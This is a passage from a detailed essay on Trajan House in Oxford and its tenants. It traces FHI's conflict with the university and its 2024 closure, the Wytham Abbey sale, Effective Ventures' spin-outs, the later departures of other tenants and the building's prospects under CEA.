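FHI and GPI belonged to a faculty full of philosophers who did not share their views, which should have protected them well against insularity. But the faculty and FHI judged work differently. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Other academics could recognise GPI's work more easily, which made GPI the better example of a tenant that answered to outsiders.

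The University of Oxford also deserves part of the blame for any lack of variety at FHI. Sandberg writes in his history of the institute that the university's rules made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy, and sometimes blocked candidates from under-represented groups.

Ough calls the new office "EA HQ" and thinks moving there made intellectual sense for FHI but may not have helped its already poor relations with the university. If that is right, the move weakened FHI's tie to the university, which gave it its best answer to the charge of insularity.

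### The manor house

Effective Ventures' other well-known property was Wytham Abbey, a 15th-century manor house just outside Oxford. The charity bought it in April 2022 to host conferences and give researchers a place to work together. In principle, such a venue could make a movement less insular than an office would, because it brings in people who live and work elsewhere.

Hautala, writing for the group Effective Altruism for Christians, reports that critics considered the purchase an obviously bad and self-serving use of money, and that jokes about effective altruists buying a castle soon spread. Within the movement, some members were suspicious, while others found the reasons for buying it sensible. Those who found the decision reasonable may have known more about it than the outside critics did, but they should have expected the ridicule.

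The project later closed. According to a statement quoted in the Oxford Clarion, it had met its donors' standard for funding at the time, but less money was now available for work on global catastrophic risks. Effective Ventures said that the proceeds of the sale would go to "high-impact charities". Its chief executive, Rob Gledhill, later added that some would pay for Effective Ventures' own general costs, as he considered it a high-impact charity.

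The sale left less money to share out than planned. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) put the house on the market in the summer of 2024 at the price it had paid. On the advice of property experts, it then cut the asking price heavily and wrote £8.6 million off the value in its accounts. In November 2025 it sold the house for £6 million, about 41% of the earlier book value. The trustees blamed a weaker property market, and the loss is better evidence of a bad investment than of insularity. Trajan House carried less of this risk because Effective Ventures only leased its part of the building and could hand the office on without finding a buyer.

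## Departures and a new start, 2023 to 2026

Four of the seven organisations with offices at Trajan House in 2022 had left by April 2026: FHI, GovAI, GPI and Our World in Data. CEA and Forethought remained as the main tenants. The Global Challenges Project may also have left, since the building's manager did not mention it when naming current and past occupants that month.

### FHI's last years

FHI was already in trouble with the Faculty of Philosophy when it moved into Trajan House. Several former staff told Ough that relations had worsened in 2018, when the faculty got a new chair. Sandberg recalls that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it, and that an FHI administrator made this a unit of work called "the Oxford". FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million it received from Open Philanthropy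 in 2018, because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and then froze hiring altogether.

Former staff believed the faculty intended the freeze to stifle them. Even work on the pandemic ran into difficulty. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, led a project forecasting the first wave of Covid-19 and was offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world. Some of the money would have paid for outside software engineers. The university found the grant too complicated to accept, so the extension never happened.

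FHI could only occasionally negotiate an exception to the hiring freeze, so it shrank as people left. By June 2022 it had as many staff as in 2017. That month it lost Singh, who had sometimes worked 22-hour days to keep it running. The faculty lent it a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of those hours.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996. In it he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. He published the email himself with an apology, which some of his staff disliked. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. During those months he could not contact his colleagues, and the university would not discuss FHI's future with them because that was a matter for Bostrom as director.

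Senior staff looked for a solution. They considered appointing a chief executive to manage FHI while Bostrom led the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university as GovAI had done. But they valued their connection with Oxford, and none of the plans went ahead. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 a university IT worker told Hammond, at his desk in Trajan House, that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April. University staff then barred the building's other occupants from using FHI's empty room.

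### Why FHI closed

According to Bostrom, the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the decision to close it. Oxford has said little and has not contradicted him. It stated publicly that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so.

Cherwell, the student newspaper, reported in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* that Bostrom blamed "administrative headwinds" and a "pressure to conform". Sandberg wrote of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he also admitted that FHI put too little effort into university politics to build a lasting relationship with the faculty. FHI several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and it kept its informal structure for too long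 as it grew.

The faculty's known complaints were mostly small. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, so the faculty had many such problems to deal with. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, which the university did not appreciate. Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter eventually reached the faculty, and Bostrom estimated that this set FHI back administratively by about a year.

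Most of this account comes from FHI's side, because the faculty's chair declined to talk to Ough. Still, FHI's defenders and critics both describe a quarrel about administration that began before FHI shared offices on Mill Street. A former CEA employee told Ough that the university had "a weird beef" with effective altruism, so moving in with CEA may have made things slightly worse. But GPI also shared offices with CEA and belonged to the same faculty, and it stayed open 15 months longer than FHI.

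### Effective Ventures breaks up

While FHI was closing, the charity that ran the building was dismantling itself. In November 2023 the trustees of Effective Ventures decided to spin out all its projects, meaning that each would move into a legal entity of its own. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) gives the dates in its accounts:

- GovAI left on 15 November 2024.
- Forethought left on 28 February 2025.
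- 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, left on 31 March 2025.
- Non-Trivial, which runs an online fellowship for teenagers, left on 11 April 2025.

The charity's average number of employees fell from 109 to 68 in a year, and it expects to wind down in 2026 or later.

The trustees said only that separate organisations would serve the charity's purposes best. They decided this a year after FTX collapsed, and an obvious attraction of separate charities is that one project's legal or financial trouble does not spread to the rest. When the Centre for Effective Altruism announced its departure, it said it wanted its own operations staff and a form of governance that suited it. It expected the move to take one to two years.

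These changes of employer and legal status did not require anyone to move offices. Forethought left the charity but stayed in the building, and GovAI still had its office in Oxford several months after its spin-out. However, the break-up left Trajan House in need of a new operator, and CEA took over in August 2025. It was the natural choice because it was the charity's largest project and had been in the building from the start.

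### GovAI, GPI and Our World in Data

GovAI had already left the university in 2021. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy, but GovAI said at the time that it left because Dafoe had the chance of a senior job at the AI laboratory DeepMind and the university would not let him hold both posts.

GovAI made its second move, from Oxford to London, in the first half of 2025. It still listed its office in Oxford in *Research Management Associate/Research Manager (Fellowship)*, a job advertisement that closed in March, but expected to move before the successful applicant started. On 6 June, GovAI announced the opening of its London office. Its summer fellows were due to start there three days later, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2025*.

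GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that he wanted the new office to become "a major AI governance hub". GovAI was also outgrowing its old office. Applications for its three-month fellowships rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, when it brought 36 fellows to Oxford. In 2025 it took 74, split between London and Washington. A cohort of about thirty would have been hard to fit into a building where some 80 people worked, mostly in small rooms.

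GovAI was still interested in shared offices. Garfinkel reports in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it tried offering co-working space and networking events in London. It seems to have wanted neighbours closer to government and the AI companies, which Trajan House could not provide.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. Its *History of GPI* gives the date but no reason, and says that other researchers will continue many of GPI's lines of work. The institute had changed directors earlier. *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* describes how Vivalt took leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves.

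Lack of money may have caused GPI's closure, but the evidence is thin. Open Philanthropy had recommended £2.4 million for GPI's operating costs, on top of a grant in February 2023. Effective Ventures still held £268,159 for the institute a month before it closed, though that would not have funded it for long. Nobody has published evidence that GPI quarrelled with the Faculty of Philosophy as FHI did, although FHI's history may lead some people to suspect it.

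Our World in Data left at some point between 2022 and April 2026. Neither the exact date nor the reason is public.

FHI fell out with its faculty, and GovAI wanted to be in London. The other two organisations' reasons for leaving are unknown. Nothing suggests that sharing a building caused any of these departures, but those two could have had complaints about the office that haven't been reported.

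### The office under CEA

Asher Benter, who manages the building for CEA, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 April 2026 that the main aim was to find three to five more resident organisations within a year. Benter offered private offices to groups of three to more than twenty people, so the spare space could hold anywhere from nine people to a hundred. FHI, GPI and GovAI probably used to occupy much of it.

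The building could host visiting teams of up to 30 for a few days or weeks, and workshops and training courses for up to 50 people. Individuals could rent a desk or try one out first. The month of visits in June 2026 was partly a way to show the building to people who might stay.

People from several other organisations already had desks there, including 80,000 Hours, the funder Coefficient Giving, Longview (which advises large donors) and the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI). Most used Trajan House as a base for a few staff rather than as a headquarters. The building was therefore becoming less like a group of neighbouring institutes and more like a co-working space for people with a common purpose.

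Benter also hoped to attract people working on new subjects, and gave the example of "post-AGI flourishing", or how to live well once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The subject already has a connection with the building through Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), which came out as FHI was closing and is about a world in which the development of superintelligent AI has gone well.

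### Neighbours in Oxford and the pull of London

Many people still work on AI safety and governance in Oxford, but most of them work outside Trajan House. The clearest exception is the student-founded Oxford AI Safety Initiative. Some of its people work at Trajan House, which gives the building a link to undergraduates and doctoral students now that its university tenants have left.

The Oxford Martin School, in the centre of the city, has an AI Governance Initiative (AIGI). According to AIGI's *Autumn Newsletter* (2025), its team was growing and had started work on finance, covering how AI might cause parts of the financial system to fail and how investors might reduce the risks of AI. Its ties to Trajan House are through people. Ord went to work on AI governance at the school after FHI closed, and the initiative has proposed projects for GovAI's fellows in London.

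The university has meanwhile been bringing its own groups together in one building. The Oxford Internet Institute moved from three buildings on St Giles to the new Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, which also houses several faculties (Oxford Internet Institute, 2025). The Institute for Ethics in AI has moved there too. Neither institute has a known tie to Trajan House. A philosopher who wants to discuss AI now has more colleagues to choose from at the Schwarzman Centre than at Trajan House, and those colleagues are less likely to share the same assumptions.

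London is the stronger competitor for organisations that want to influence policy or talk to AI developers. In April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a move to 88,500 square feet at King's Cross, with room for more than double its 200 London staff, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office* (2026). GovAI had already left Oxford by then, but the new office is another reason for others to follow. Benter mentions good transport links to London as one of Oxford's attractions, but they are less useful to someone who needs to be in London three days a week than to a researcher with one meeting a month there.

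### Does Oxford's record support the project?

Benter's main argument for the office is that the concept of existential risk, longtermism and the field of AI governance all came out of research in Oxford that was "speculative and uncertain at the time". Benter thinks the conditions behind this work remain, and lists them as "academic density, intellectual freedom, and focus over pace".

All three ideas are older than the office. Benter credits a community in Oxford rather than the building, so the dates do not refute the argument, but they do make it a better argument for working in Oxford than for working at Trajan House. Sandberg is more modest about the credit, writing that FHI was often not the only early group to work on its subjects and that many of its associates elsewhere did "the lion's share" of building the new fields.

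The conditions are probably different too. Oxford is as full of academics as ever, but the building no longer has a university institute among its main tenants. Littlegate House had FHI and GPI, whose researchers belonged to the university and could supervise its students.

Intellectual freedom may have improved. Forethought does not need a philosophy faculty's permission to hire a programmer, and a project like Kulveit's would probably have been easier to fund there. But leaving the university has not ended the dependence on one main donor, which also limits freedom.

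The preference for focus over pace is the hardest to reconcile with what the occupants now study. Forethought works on the transition to superintelligent AI, which it thinks could be rapid. Bostrom spent about five years on *Superintelligence*, and Ough reports that *Deep Utopia* may be Bostrom's last book because he now considers shorter projects more suitable. People who expect AI to change the world within a few years have less reason to value a quiet place for slow work, unless everyone else is neglecting that work. FHI originally bet on doing slow work that others neglected, and that could still be a good bet.

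### Work since the move

The occupants' work since 2021 is a better guide to the office than the ideas of the 2000s. Although FHI was shrinking, it helped write *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and started a programme on whether AI systems could be sentient and what that would mean for ethics and policy. GovAI's researchers contributed to a major report on computing power as a means of governing AI. They also studied safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use.

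GPI produced papers on population ethics, economic growth and AI, and in 2025 a collection called *Essays on Longtermism*. It also published careful criticism of its neighbours' beliefs, including "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" and "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" by David Thorstad, a philosopher at GPI. These papers count against the charge that the building only housed people who agreed with each other.

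Forethought's main contribution so far is "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025). An intelligence explosion is a very rapid improvement in AI that could happen once AI does much of the research on AI. Effective Ventures describes the paper as defining the field Forethought will work in. Forethought also prepared papers on how an intelligence explosion might unfold, on precedents for governing AGI projects internationally, and on AI tools that could help people cope with fast technological change.

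Any of this could have come from organisations in separate buildings. Papers written jointly by people from different tenants are more promising evidence that sharing a building mattered. The best example is "Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" (2024), by Greaves of GPI, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and two others. Greaves is a moral philosopher, and Heim and Anderljung specialise in AI regulation; a shared cafeteria is supposed to bring such people together. The paper argues that controlling which AI systems companies develop will become harder as the number of developers grows, so societies should also prepare to avoid, withstand and repair the harm that such systems do.

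Hammond, who was at FHI until it closed, also co-wrote "Visibility into AI Agents" (2024) with 11 others, including several people from GovAI. The paper compares ways of tracking AI systems that act with little supervision, such as giving them identifiers and logging what they do.

Both papers fit the hope that neighbours would work together, but their authors had other ways to meet. GovAI had developed within FHI, and GPI had shared Littlegate House with both. The institutes had also collaborated before. A 2020 GPI working paper on economic growth and existential risk came from work by Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an intern at FHI, and Philip Trammell, an economist affiliated with GPI. None of the authors appears to have publicly credited Trajan House with bringing them together.
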